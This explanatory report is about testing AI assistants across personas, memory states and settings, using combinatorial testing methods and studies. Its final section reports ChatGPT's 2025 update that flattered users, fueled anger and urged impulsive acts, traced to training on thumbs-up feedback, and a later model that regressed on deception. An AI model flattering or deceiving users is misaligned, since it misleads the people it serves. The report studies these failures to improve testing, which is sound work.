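# Evaluation Coverage for Models Whose Behavior Depends on Personas, Memory and User Settings

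## How personalities, memory and settings multiply what must be tested

Evaluation coverage is the extent to which a set of tests includes the conditions under which people use a system. AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, which are programs that produce text in response to text. A model's answers depend on everything it receives, and the user's question may be only a small part of that. A company can give the model a new personality, notes about the user or access to the web without retraining it. Any of these changes might alter how it handles a dangerous request, a false belief or a person in distress. Safety testers usually send a fixed list of prompts to the model in one or a few configurations, and the results may not hold in the others.

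A *configuration* is one complete choice of personality, memory state and settings for a model. A *factor* is one thing that can vary, such as personality, and its *values* are the options it can take. These terms come from the design of experiments, where "level" is more common than "value". O'Brien (2025) applies them to language models in *Advancing the Test Science of LLM-enabled Systems*, which is written for US military testers. She warns that even a simple system that answers from a set of documents has so many factors that testing them all soon becomes infeasible, so testers have to choose among them.

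### What reaches the model besides the user's message

The *system prompt* is the set of instructions that a company or developer places before the conversation, and it often specifies the model's personality. A *personality preset* is a style of answering that the user picks from a menu. ChatGPT has a default and six others: Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient and Cynical. OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* describes four further traits (warmth, enthusiasm, headers and lists, emojis) that the user can turn up, turn down or leave alone. Four traits with three positions each make 81 combinations, and applying these to all seven personalities gives 567 styles.

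According to an OpenAI help page, changing ChatGPT's personality affects how it communicates but not its safety rules. This describes the design, so testers still have to measure whether the model refuses the same requests under the Cynical personality as under the default. OpenAI also notes that a saved memory asking for serious replies may override or weaken the chosen personality. Testing the Quirky personality on a new account may therefore reveal little about how it behaves on an account with two years of history.

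Users can also write *custom instructions*, free text that applies to all their chats. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions* gives the limit as 1,500 characters on the cheaper plans and 5,000 on the others, enough for a character sketch or a list of political convictions.

Reasoning effort is the amount of computation the model spends before it answers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* lists five levels, from Instant to Pro, and the choice of level can also change which model answers. Reaching a usage limit can also change the configuration, even if the user hasn't changed any settings. On the most expensive plan, a user who exhausts the weekly limit for GPT-6 Pro moves automatically to GPT-5.6 at medium effort.

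A conversation can also change the configuration by changing the user's age band. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, the system estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18 from signals such as conversation topics, hours of use and account age. A revised estimate can move an adult into the teenage version, which has tighter limits on graphic violence, romantic roleplay and dieting content. Stating an age between 13 and 17 has the same effect, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026).

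Tools add outside text, such as search results, files and email, to what the model reads. Search results can depend on memory, because ChatGPT may use remembered details about the user to word a web search. The model may therefore read different web pages for two people who ask the same question with search on.

### How memory works

A *memory state* is everything stored about a user or past tasks that can reach the model at a given moment. The system extracts statements from conversations ("the user is vegetarian"), stores them, retrieves some or all of them when a new conversation needs them, and inserts them into the model's input text.

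The simplest memory design involves almost no retrieval. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for the risks of long-term memory, treats a user's memory as a set of short statements, M = {m₁, …, mₙ}. The assistant puts the whole set into the system prompt and adds the new question q after it, so the model answers the combined text [M, q]. A tester can easily imitate this by writing a plausible set of statements and pasting it into the system prompt.

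Other designs are harder to imitate. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Claude saves memories as separate topics during a chat and can also search old conversations for passages relevant to the current request. With search, the text that reaches the model depends on the question as well as on what is stored, so one user's memory can be harmless for a question about recipes and harmful for one about medication. Each project also has its own memory, so a single user may have several memory states on the same day. Google lets Gemini draw on past chats, connected Google apps and the user's own instructions.

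Memory also changes when nobody is using it. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a system, which the company began rolling out in June 2026, that works in the background to combine information from many conversations and revise it over time. In its example, a note that the user is going to Singapore in July later becomes a note that the user went. A tester's copy of an account's memory may therefore be out of date within days.

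Testers also cannot see everything that memory contributes to an answer. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* says that the visible summary omits some of what memory can draw on, and that the list of sources under an answer may not show every factor that shaped it. Turning memory off does not provide a completely blank baseline either, because the system can still use limited context for safety purposes in rare, high-risk situations.

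### Counting one assistant

Consider an invented assistant, simpler than any of these products.

| Factor | Values | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Personality | a default and seven presets | 8 |
| Memory state | empty, a few facts, a long profile, a full chat history | 4 |
| Custom instructions | none, about style, about the user's beliefs | 3 |
| Reasoning effort | low, medium, high | 3 |
| Age band | under 18, adult | 2 |
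| Web search | on, off | 2 |

Multiplying the numbers in the last column gives 1,152 configurations. A modest safety test might use 1,000 prompts and sample 10 answers to each, because a model can give different answers to the same prompt. Running that test in every configuration requires 11.52 million responses.

Generating and grading these responses would cost about $115,000 at an assumed one cent each, which a large company could perhaps afford. But the invented assistant has only 8 styles. Using ChatGPT's 567 instead raises the total to 81,648 configurations and 816 million responses. The company would have to repeat all the tests after an update because, as O'Brien points out, small changes to a system can noticeably change its performance.

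Real products offer menus of this size. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, counted 72 configurations for GPT-5.6 across two OpenAI products, Work and Codex, before including personality or memory. He multiplied the two products by three model sizes, six effort levels and two speeds. The count is somewhat lower when a product rules out some combinations, such as when a subscription plan lacks the highest effort level.

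The least reliable number in the table is the 4 for memory, because "a long profile" covers a huge number of different profiles. The samples in *PersistBench* contain 10 memories on average. If a user's store held 10 statements drawn from a list of 1,000, there would be more than 10²³ possible stores, and real statements are not limited to such a list. ChatGPT has no separate storage limit on what it can reference from chat history. A tester can try every personality but can only sample memory states, and then has to argue that the sample resembles the rest. Custom instructions have the same problem on a smaller scale.

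### From separate failure rates to an overall one

Suppose each configuration c has a failure rate p_c, the fraction of its responses that are unsafe or otherwise wrong by some agreed standard. Let w_c be its *use share*, the fraction of all real responses that the assistant produces under that configuration. The overall failure rate P is then the sum, over all configurations, of use share times failure rate:

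P = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w₁₁₅₂p₁₁₅₂

A bad configuration can barely affect this sum if it is rarely used. If a configuration accounts for 0.1 percent of use and fails in 20 percent of its responses, and nothing else ever fails, the overall failure rate is 0.02 percent, or one response in 5,000. An assistant that gives 100 million responses a day would still produce 20,000 failures a day, all of them for people using that configuration.

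The formula also shows why a high failure rate in testing may be a poor guide to ordinary use. Pulipaka and colleagues tested 18 models and found a median failure rate of 53 percent on cases where memories from one part of life could intrude on an unrelated question. The median was 97 percent on cases meant to provoke *sycophancy*, which means excessively agreeing with, flattering or mirroring the user. They built the cases using an automated search that favored combinations of memory and question on which models failed, and human reviewers then checked that the results were realistic. This is a sensible way to find failures, but it measures p only for deliberately hard cases and does not estimate w. If a memory state that fails 97 percent of the time lay behind one response in 10,000, it would add about 0.01 percentage points to P.

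The other formula applies when a test finds no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance that n independent trials all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5 percent. For large n, it is about 3/n (the 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up). So after 1,000 trials without a failure, a tester can be 95 percent confident that the rate is below roughly 0.3 percent, and after 10,000, below roughly 0.03 percent.

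The bound applies only to the configurations the tester sampled, in the proportions sampled. Ten thousand clean trials under the default settings do not limit the failure rate in any other configuration. If the tested configurations account for 90 percent of use, the other 10 percent could fail every time. Without assumptions about those untested configurations, the bound on the overall failure rate cannot fall below 10 percent, however many more trials the tester runs on the default. Spreading the 10,000 trials evenly over all 1,152 configurations leaves 8 or 9 for each, and nine clean trials rule out only failure rates above about 28 percent.

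Repeated answers to the same prompt tend to pass or fail together, so 1,000 prompts sampled 10 times each provide less evidence than 10,000 independent trials. In the worst case, they provide only as much evidence as 1,000 trials, and the true bound is ten times looser than the one calculated from 10,000.

Which configurations are tested can matter far more than how many trials are run. For the configuration with a 20 percent failure rate, 14 trials give a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure. Sampling at random from real use takes about 15,000 trials to give the same chance, because that configuration comes up so rarely. A tester who suspects the right configurations can avoid most of those trials with *stratified sampling*, running a chosen number of tests on each group of configurations and then weighting the results by each group's share of use. This shortcut isn't available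 to a tester who doesn't know where to look.

### Three meanings of coverage

When a company reports that it tested a model "across settings", the phrase could refer to any of three quantities.

*Coverage of configurations* is the fraction of all configurations that appear in the test. Testing the invented assistant only under its default settings covers 1 of 1,152, or 0.09 percent.

*Coverage of combinations* is the fraction of all possible combinations of values, for a chosen number of factors, that appear in at least one tested configuration. The assistant has 189 possible pairs of values, such as a playful personality with a long profile, or high effort with search off. Each configuration contains 15 of these pairs, so testing only the default covers about 8 percent of them. A well-chosen set of 32 configurations, called a *covering array*, can contain all 189 pairs while including under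 3 percent of all configurations.

*Coverage of use* is the share of responses that come from tested configurations. If 60 percent of responses come from people who never open the settings menu, testing the default alone covers 60 percent of use. The 32 configurations that together contain every pair could cover very little, since many of them might be ones that hardly anyone chooses.

High coverage of use supports a claim about the average response, while coverage of combinations is better suited to finding unexpected failures. Full coverage of configurations would do both, but nobody can achieve it with real memory. How much this matters depends on how the factors combine to affect the response.

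Settings may affect behavior smoothly and independently of one another. Each personality, memory state or effort level would then raise or lower the failure rate by its own fixed amount, and a slightly longer memory would change behavior only slightly. Describing the invented assistant would take only 17 numbers, one for the default and one for each of the 16 alternatives to it. A tester could vary one factor at a time and calculate the failure rates for the remaining combinations. Some shifts may also improve safety. *Personalization Meets Safety*, a survey by Luo, Han and colleagues (2026), cites an evaluation in which giving models context about the user raised safety scores by 43.2 percent.

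Some combinations of settings may fail in ways that the individual settings do not predict. A *t-way interaction* is an effect that appears only when t factors take particular values together. Suppose the default configuration fails 1 percent of the time, a playful personality alone 1.5 percent, and a long memory profile alone 2 percent. With both switched on, a tester would expect 2.5 percent if the increases add and 3 percent if they multiply. A result of 20 percent would be a two-way interaction, and testing each setting alone would not have found it. Luo and colleagues observe that existing work analyzes personalization techniques separately rather than in combination, so these combinations have the least published evidence.

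## Testing every pair of settings: what software failures show

There is little evidence about combinations of settings in AI assistants, but software engineers have decades of evidence from other systems. A web server also has dozens of settings, and nobody can test every combination. In 1999, researchers at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, began reading records of real software failures and counting how many factors had to take particular values for each failure to occur. If that number is nearly always small, a tester can skip most configurations and still find most failures.

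### How many factors a failure needs

Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, examined 329 error reports from a NASA system that gathers and stores scientific data. They counted how many factors had to combine to cause each failure. In their example, a microwave oven that fails when the power is on high and the time is 20 minutes has a two-factor failure. About two thirds of the NASA failures needed only one factor, and none needed more than four.

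*Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010) puts these results in a table with five other data sets. The percentages are cumulative, so the 97 for medical devices means that 97 percent of those failures needed one or two factors.

| System | One factor | Up to two | Up to three | Up to four | Up to five | Up to six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 66 | 97 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
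| Web browser | 29 | 76 | 95 | 97 | 99 | 100 |
| Web server | 42 | 70 | 89 | 96 | 96 | 100 |
| NASA database | 68 | 93 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Network security software | 17 | 62 | 87 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| Aircraft collision-avoidance module | not reported | 53 | 74 | 89 | 100 | 100 |

The last row is weaker evidence than the others, because researchers planted those errors themselves.

Most software failures need one or two factors to trigger them, and progressively fewer need three or more. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei call this pattern the *interaction rule*. According to NIST's *Combinatorial testing*, a page last updated in 2025, nobody has since found a failure that needs more than six.

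The underlying records have gaps. Only 109 of the 342 medical device recalls contained enough detail to count the factors. Kuhn and Reilly (2002), in *An Investigation of the Applicability of Design of Experiments to Software Testing*, classified the 194 browser bugs and 171 server bugs, and they warn that the reports do not describe how much testing people had done. Perhaps the simple bugs were just the ones people had found so far. On the other hand, the server counts could be too high, because server reports often list all the settings in force, including some that may have been irrelevant.

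Kuhn, Kacker and Lei suggest why the counts are so low. A program branches at conditions its programmers wrote, such as "pressure below 10 and volume above 300", and few of these conditions involve many variables. Among 7,685 conditions in aircraft software, 74 percent involved a single variable and 94 percent involved one or two. The longest involved 19. They also suspect that developers fix the simple failures first, which would leave the more complicated ones in mature products. The 2004 data offer little support for this, since the medical devices were already on the market and had simpler failures than the browser and server, which were still in development. But Kacker, Kuhn and Ratliff did find that bugs that are hard to reproduce tended to involve more interacting factors, in *The Relationship Between Software Bug Type and Number of Factors Involved*.

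If no failure in a system needs more than t factors, then testing every combination of values for every set of t factors will find everything that exhaustive testing would find. Kuhn and colleagues add in the 2004 paper that each factor must have a small number of distinct values and that the system's behavior must not depend on complicated sequences of events. They also acknowledge that nobody can know t in advance, and they suggest estimating it from past failures in similar software. If a long record of those failures never shows one that needed more than four factors, then testing all combinations of five leaves some margin.

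The share of failures that testing only pairs of settings would miss depends on the system. In the table, it is 3 percent for medical devices and 38 percent for network security software.

### Covering arrays

A covering array can contain every combination of values of any t factors, and pairs are the most common choice. Take an assistant with four on/off settings: memory, custom instructions, web search and a playful personality. There are 16 configurations. Writing 0 for off and 1 for on, these five contain every pair of values:

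| Test | Memory | Custom instructions | Web search | Playful personality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

To check this, choose any two columns and read down them. All four of 00, 01, 10 and 11 should appear.

| Columns | Values in tests 1 to 5 |
|---|---|
| Memory, custom instructions | 00, 01, 10, 11, 11 |
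| Memory, web search | 00, 01, 11, 10, 11 |
| Memory, playful personality | 00, 01, 11, 11, 10 |
| Custom instructions, web search | 00, 11, 01, 10, 11 |
| Custom instructions, playful personality | 00, 11, 01, 11, 10 |
| Web search, playful personality | 00, 11, 11, 01, 10 |

Five tests can cover all 24 pairs because each test contains six pairs. Together, the tests have room for 30.

The five tests would miss a failure that occurs only when memory is off, custom instructions are off and web search is on. That combination is 001 in the first three columns, which contain only 000, 011, 101, 110 and 111. The array contains 20 of the 32 possible triples, and the tests would also miss any failure that needs one of the other 12.

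The number of tests saved grows quickly with the number of factors. In an example from Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, ten on/off settings have 1,024 configurations, but 13 tests cover every combination of values for any three settings. For n factors with v values each, the number of tests needed to cover every combination of values for any t factors grows in proportion to vᵗ log n. Adding factors therefore requires few extra tests, while adding values to each factor or raising t requires many.

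### The assistant with 1,152 configurations

The invented assistant from the previous section has six factors, with 8, 4, 3, 3, 2 and 2 values. Its two largest factors, personality and memory state, form 8 × 4 = 32 pairs. Each test has one personality and one memory state, so it covers exactly one of those pairs, and covering them all takes at least 32 tests. For triples, the three largest factors give 8 × 4 × 3 = 96 combinations, so by the same argument at least 96 tests are needed. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Qin, Cui and colleagues, 2026) gives the general lower bound for combinations of t factors, which is the product of the t largest numbers of values.

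For this assistant, 32 tests are enough to cover all pairs and 96 to cover all triples, because the smaller factors fit into the same tests. The costs below assume, as before, 10,000 responses per configuration at one cent each.

| Combinations covered | Minimum configurations | Share of all 1,152 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 32 | 2.8% | $3,200 |
| Triples | 96 | 8.3% | $9,600 |
| Fours | at least 288 | 25% | $28,800 or more |
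| Fives | at least 576 | 50% | $57,600 or more |
| Sixes | 1,152 | 100% | $115,200 |

No failure in the NIST data needed more than six factors to trigger it. The assistant has only six factors, so covering every six-factor combination would mean testing every possible configuration.

Real products also rule out some combinations, so the tester has to apply those rules while building the array instead of deleting forbidden tests afterwards. *A Survey of Constrained Combinatorial Testing* (Wu, Nie and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a word processor whose font settings have 72 combinations. Nine tests cover every pair, but three of them turn on superscript and subscript for the same character, which the program forbids. Deleting those three also loses allowed pairs that appear in no other test, such as italic text with a red underline color.

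Rules can also combine to imply new ones that nobody wrote down. Suppose an assistant switches web search off for users under 18 and allows high reasoning effort only with search on. Then no user under 18 can have high reasoning effort, and testing that pair would waste money on a configuration no user can reach.

Finding the smallest array under complicated constraints is NP-hard, as *SeqTG* (2026) notes, so no known method solves every large case quickly. Testers usually use a *greedy* method instead, which repeatedly adds the test that contains the most missing pairs until none are missing. IPOG, an algorithm NIST recommends, works through the factors in order. For the invented assistant, it would start with the 32 combinations of personality and memory. It would then give each of the 32 a value for custom instructions, choosing values that add as many new pairs as possible, and do the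 same for effort, age band and search. It adds extra tests only if some pairs are still missing at the end of a step. The resulting array may be somewhat larger than the minimum, but this rarely matters when the alternative is testing every combination.

### A web generator tested in every variant

Failure records only include failures that somebody noticed, so finding out what a covering array misses requires a system whose failures are all known. JHipster comes close. It generates the code for a web application from the user's choice of database, login method, build tool and other options. Halin, Nuttinck and colleagues (2017), in *Test them all, is it worth it?*, built and tested all of its variants, more than 26,000 in total. This took 80 machines four nights, after about eight person-months of preparation.

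Of 26,256 variants, 9,376 (35.7 percent) failed. Six faults in the code accounted for nearly all of these failures. Five of the faults caused failures only when two particular settings were combined. The sixth required four settings: a particular database, a single-program design, no search engine, and packaging with the Docker tool. The researchers could then check how many of the six faults each sampling method would have found.

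| Method | Variants tested | Faults found, out of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Popular variants chosen by the JHipster team | 12 | 0 |
| Random choice | 12 | 2.7 on average |
| Every single value | 8 | 2 |
| Every pair | 41 | 5 |
| Random choice | 41 | 4.5 on average |
| Every triple | 126 | 6 |
| Random choice | 126 | 5.3 on average |

The array of pairs found all five two-factor faults, as guaranteed, but missed the fault that needed four factors. The array of triples found that fault by luck, since any set of tests that contains all triples also contains many combinations of four.

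Random choice did almost as well as the arrays because most of the faults were common. The most common, a clash between a database and a build tool, broke 3,519 variants. Arrays help more with rare faults. The rarest of the six, a clash between another database and logging in through social networks, broke only 128 variants, or 0.5 percent. A random sample of 41 variants has about an 18 percent chance of including one of them, whereas an array that covers every pair of settings always includes one.

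The team's own 12 variants had no failures, whereas 12 variants picked at random would all work only about once in 200 tries. But the developers tested their 12 after every change to the code, so they had presumably already fixed whatever broke there. They told Halin and colleagues that they had chosen popular options because a bug in a very popular option does far more damage than one in a rarely used option. That is a reasonable argument for covering the options people use most, but it leaves the clean results as very weak evidence about the other 26,000 variants. Similarly, when an AI company repeatedly tests and repairs its default configuration, clean results there are weak evidence about its other configurations.

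JHipster's users had already reported the important faults within weeks, without exhaustive testing. Halin and colleagues take this as reassurance that bug databases fairly approximate all the faults in a system, which strengthens the NIST figures. But I expect the approximation to hold less well for assistants.

When a broken JHipster variant fails to compile or start, its user sees an error message, but no such message appears when an assistant agrees too readily with a user, who may even like the answer.

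### Where language models differ

One attempt is normally enough to tell whether a JHipster variant builds, but a language model can give a safe answer to a prompt 99 times and an unsafe one the next time. Suppose a configuration fails on a certain prompt 1 percent of the time. By the earlier formula, the chance that 100 samples show no failure is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37 percent. A 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure requires 299 samples.

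The extra sampling can cancel most of the savings from a covering array. Testing 32 configurations instead of 1,152 divides the work by 36, but taking 299 samples per prompt instead of 10 multiplies it by about 30. With 1,000 prompts, the covering array would need 9.6 million responses, compared with 11.5 million for testing every configuration with 10 samples per prompt. If the failure affects many prompts, the tester needs fewer samples of each, because samples from different prompts then all count toward the 299.

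Frequent failures take far fewer samples to find. At a 20 percent failure rate, the 14 samples calculated earlier come to 448 per prompt for the whole array. An array of pairs is therefore a good way to screen for large interactions, but it can't easily rule out small ones.

Nearly every configuration of a language model also fails sometimes, so the tester has to compare failure rates to find an interaction. The tester needs about 2,300 responses from each of two configurations to have an 80 percent chance of distinguishing a 2 percent failure rate from a 1 percent rate at the usual 5 percent significance level. Even then, the cause remains unclear, because any of the 15 pairs of values in each configuration might be responsible. JHipster's developers could usually find the cause by examining a failed build. With an assistant, the tester would have to change one factor at a time and measure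 again.

Memory causes a different problem, because a category such as "a long profile" includes very different memory states. Software testers often group numbers into categories, assuming that the software handles every value in a category the same way. That assumption is plausible for ages between 30 and 40, but less plausible for long profiles, since one may consist of recipes and another may mention an eating disorder.

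Splitting memory into several factors would help and need not require more tests. A tester could replace the four memory states with six yes/no factors, such as whether the profile is long, mentions health problems or records political beliefs. The number of configurations would rise from 1,152 to 18,432, but the lower bound on the number of tests needed to cover all pairs would fall from 32 to 24, because the two largest factors would now have 8 and 3 values. However, it is hard to know which six features of a memory matter.

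The condition about sequences of events is also a problem, because an assistant's memory builds up over many conversations and their order may affect what it stores. Two users with very different histories could fall into the same category.

Finally, nobody has compiled a record of language model failures that could be used to choose t. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei's explanation for software doesn't transfer well, because it relies on programmers writing conditions with few variables. In a language model, the personality instructions, stored memories and question all go into the same calculation, and no programmer decided which of them could interact. Perhaps most failures still need only one or two factors. Many factors may also each raise the failure rate a little, in which case there is no clear answer to how many factors a failure "needs".

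### Attempts on language models

Some researchers have applied these methods to language models anyway, mostly by varying the question. Chandrasekaran, Patel and colleagues, in *Evaluating Large Language Model Robustness using Combinatorial Testing*, changed the order of the options in multiple-choice questions. Four options have 24 possible orders. A *sequence covering array* is a set of orders in which any t items appear in every possible order relative to one another, though other items may come between them. For four options taken three at a time, six orders are enough:

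ADBC, BACD, BDCA, CABD, CDBA, DACB

There are 24 ordered triples of options, and each line contains four of them, so the six lines contain every triple exactly once. The researchers asked GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old OpenAI model, questions from eight subjects, with the options in their original order and in these six orders. For some questions, the model changed its answer in at least half of the reordered versions. A small array can therefore expose sensitivity to order, but this test doesn't show whether six orders would be enough for a newer model or for something more complicated than four options.

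*M3-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026) is closer to the JHipster study because it tested a complete set of combinations, so the researchers could see what smaller tests missed. The models answered questions about photographs. The researchers damaged the photographs in five ways, such as blurring, and the questions in five ways, such as typing errors, at four strengths each. That makes 40 single changes and 400 combinations for each of 1,500 questions. In one example, a model correctly answered "black" when the photograph was slightly blurred and again when the question contained garbled characters, but it answered "brown" with both changes at once.

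Wan and Wang took the questions that two of Alibaba's Qwen models had answered correctly in the original form and after each of the 40 single changes. Between 26 and 29 percent of these questions failed under at least one combination of changes, even though only about half a percent of the responses to combined changes were failures. Of the questions that also passed all 25 combinations with both changes at full strength, 11 to 14 percent failed under another combination.

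The researchers then compared methods of choosing 25 combinations to test for each question. The figures are the share of vulnerable questions that each method found.

| Method | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 43% | 44% |
| Covering array of pairs | 53% | 57% |
| Strongest changes first | 65% | 68% |
| Order learned from other models' failures | 80% | 80% |

The covering arrays did better than random choice but missed over 40 percent of the vulnerable questions. The type and strength of each change were separate factors, so a failure that appeared only with slight blurring and moderate garbling depended on four factors. An array that covers every pair of settings contains only 25 of the 400 combinations, so it will often miss such a failure.

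The number of factors depends on how the tester describes the system. If the tester instead treats the photograph as one factor with 20 altered versions and the question as another, the same failure involves only two factors, but covering all pairs means running all 400 combinations. Similarly, with memory, "a long profile that mentions depression" could be one value of one factor or a combination of values from two factors, so a claim that an assistant passed "all pairs" means little without the list of factors and values.

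Learning from other models worked best, and a company that updates its assistant often would already have results from earlier versions. Wan and Wang estimate that a company starting without any results would need 327,000 to 420,000 model calls to collect them from other models.

They also checked whether the failures were just random variation. They had set the models to choose the most likely next word every time, which removes most of the randomness. When they reran the failed cases and a matched set of passing cases, about 90 percent of the failed cases failed again, and fewer than 1 percent of the passing cases became failures. The gap is therefore mostly real. The models were small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may fail less often.

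A tester can also choose each new test based on earlier results. *STELLAR* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026), developed at BMW and the Technical University of Munich, does this by describing each prompt as a combination of features such as topic, politeness, slang and spelling errors. The search starts with 20 random combinations, and a language model writes a prompt for each. The system under test answers, and a second model scores the answers from 0 for unsafe to 1 for safe. The search then keeps the combinations with the lowest scores, mixes their features, changes a few at random and repeats the process.

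Sorokin and colleagues compared their search with random choice, with covering arrays for combinations of four features, and with an earlier safety-testing tool. Across a safety test and two navigation assistants, their search found 2.5 times as many failures on average, and up to 4.3 times as many. In the safety test, the four-way arrays did about as well as random choice. This is disappointing for the arrays, but they counted failing prompts rather than distinct faults, and the JHipster study shows that these two measures can favor different methods.

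The researchers also grouped similar failures in the safety test and measured how many groups each method found. On DeepSeek-V3, one of the weaker models, the adaptive search found 79 percent of the groups and the four-way arrays found 88 percent. On GPT-5-Chat, where failures were harder to find, the search found 98 percent and the arrays 96 percent. A search guided by the failures it has already found can use many of its tests on variations of the same failure, so it seems sensible to start with an array and then search around whatever fails.

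Adaptive search also depends on partial failures. If a slightly rude prompt gets a slightly worse answer, the search can try ruder prompts next. A model that misbehaves only when an exact trigger is present may show no partial failures, and the search would then do no better than guessing.

All three studies varied the user's question or picture but not the assistant's configuration. Researchers have tested personas and memory states in other ways, but no published study appears to have built a covering array over an assistant's personality, memory and settings. *Combinatorial Testing for AI-Enabled Systems*, NIST's page on its joint project with Virginia Tech, lists work on machine-learning data and autonomous systems but nothing on personas or memory. Testing every pair of settings for the invented assistant would cost a few thousand dollars, so expense is probably not the main reason that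 nobody seems to have published such a test.

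## Two ChatGPT failures found after release: flattery and goblins

OpenAI has published detailed accounts of two ChatGPT failures that its tests did not stop. In April 2025, an update made the default model flatter its users. Later that year, new models began to mention goblins, most often under a personality preset called Nerdy. The flattery was more serious, but OpenAI published better data on the goblins.

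### The flattery update

In spring 2025, ChatGPT's default model was GPT-4o, which OpenAI kept updating under the same name. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), engineers preparing an update often test many small changes to the training process separately. They then combine the changes in a single model and test it before launch.

Part of this training is *reinforcement learning*. The model writes responses to a prompt, a set of *reward signals* scores them, and training makes the model more likely to write the kind of response that scored well. One signal may score correctness and another safety, and their relative weights affect how the model behaves.

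The April update combined changes involving user feedback, memory and newer data, among others. One of them added a reward signal that used clicks on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's process has four kinds of check before launch:

| Check | What it covers | What it showed in April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed sets of questions on math, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness | Generally good results |
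| Expert testing | Informal conversations with staff who know how the model should behave | Some testers felt that the behavior was slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by malicious users, plus high-stakes topics such as suicide and health | Nothing that blocked the launch |
| A/B test | Ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage among a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model |

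In an *A/B test*, a company gives different versions of a product to different groups of users and compares the results. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes this test in more detail, drawing on New York Times interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. A handful of candidate models reached the A/B test, and the clear winner was a version known internally as HH. Users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back every day.

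According to OpenAI, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and some expert testers were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. By both accounts, some staff had noticed a problem before launch. OpenAI released the model anyway because users in the A/B test had liked it, and later admitted that this was the wrong decision.

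The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. OpenAI's *Model release notes* mentioned "subtle changes to the way it responds", which gave outside testers little reason to check the model again. Users soon complained that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. One user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. OpenAI found that the model also fueled anger and urged people to act on impulse. The company changed the system prompt on Sunday night to limit the damage and began restoring an earlier version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

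### Why the checks missed it

This failure appeared under the default settings. Testing more personalities or memory states would have helped little, because no check in the launch process measured sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of that process.

The A/B test probably covered real use best, since its users had their own memories and custom instructions. But it scored the model on signs of approval, which flattery often wins. Thumbs-up ratings had also supplied one of the reward signals, so the test partly measured whether the model had learned to earn more of them. A larger test would probably have produced the same wrong result with a smaller margin of error.

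An A/B test also measures only the difference between versions, so it can miss a problem that the older version may already have. The rollback restored a version from late March called GG. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had written that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that GG was one of those updates. In March, Altman and other leaders had already received puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. If each update is only slightly more flattering than the last, every update can pass its A/B test.

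A direct test for sycophancy under the default settings would probably have caught the problem in HH, since users noticed the change within days. Such tests were available, including one Anthropic had developed in 2022.

A recent example, *FIGS* (2026), uses conversations with several turns. GPT-6-Astra failed 27.4 percent of the 390 sycophancy cases with a baseline prompt, but only 3.1 percent with a "factual" prompt. For GPT-5.6-Sol, the rate fell from 53.8 to 7.2 percent. However, on another 110 cases, which check that a model still validates the user to an appropriate degree, the factual prompt raised the failure rate from 0.9 to 15.5 percent for GPT-6-Astra and from 0.9 to 25.5 percent for GPT-5.6-Sol. A quick change to the instructions, like the one OpenAI made that Sunday night, can therefore replace one failure with another, and a tester who measured only sycophancy would miss the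 new one.

After the rollback, OpenAI said that it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and let behavior problems block a launch even when the A/B results looked good. Until then, it had used its deception tests mainly to track progress. By September 2026, its practice seems to have changed. Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that the company dropped a planned October release because the model had become worse on deception and on asking users for authorization.

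### Did the training changes interact?

OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that the combination may have made the model sycophantic. The company believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Some invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose the primary signal takes 3 points off a flattering answer. One change adds a feedback signal that gives such an answer 2 points, leaving it 1 point behind an honest one. Another change reduces the primary signal's penalty to 1.5 points. Training still discourages flattery if only one change is made, but with both, the flattering answer comes out half a point ahead and training encourages it. An engineer who tested the two changes separately would miss the problem.

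The evidence that this happened is thin, though. OpenAI would have to train eight versions of the model, one for each combination of the three changes, and measure their sycophancy to separate the effect of each change from the effects of combining them. It has published no such comparison. User feedback alone may have caused most of the sycophancy. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the incident, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Hill and Valentino-DeVries also report that the teams who examined HH traced the problem to the heavy weight on exchanges that users had liked.

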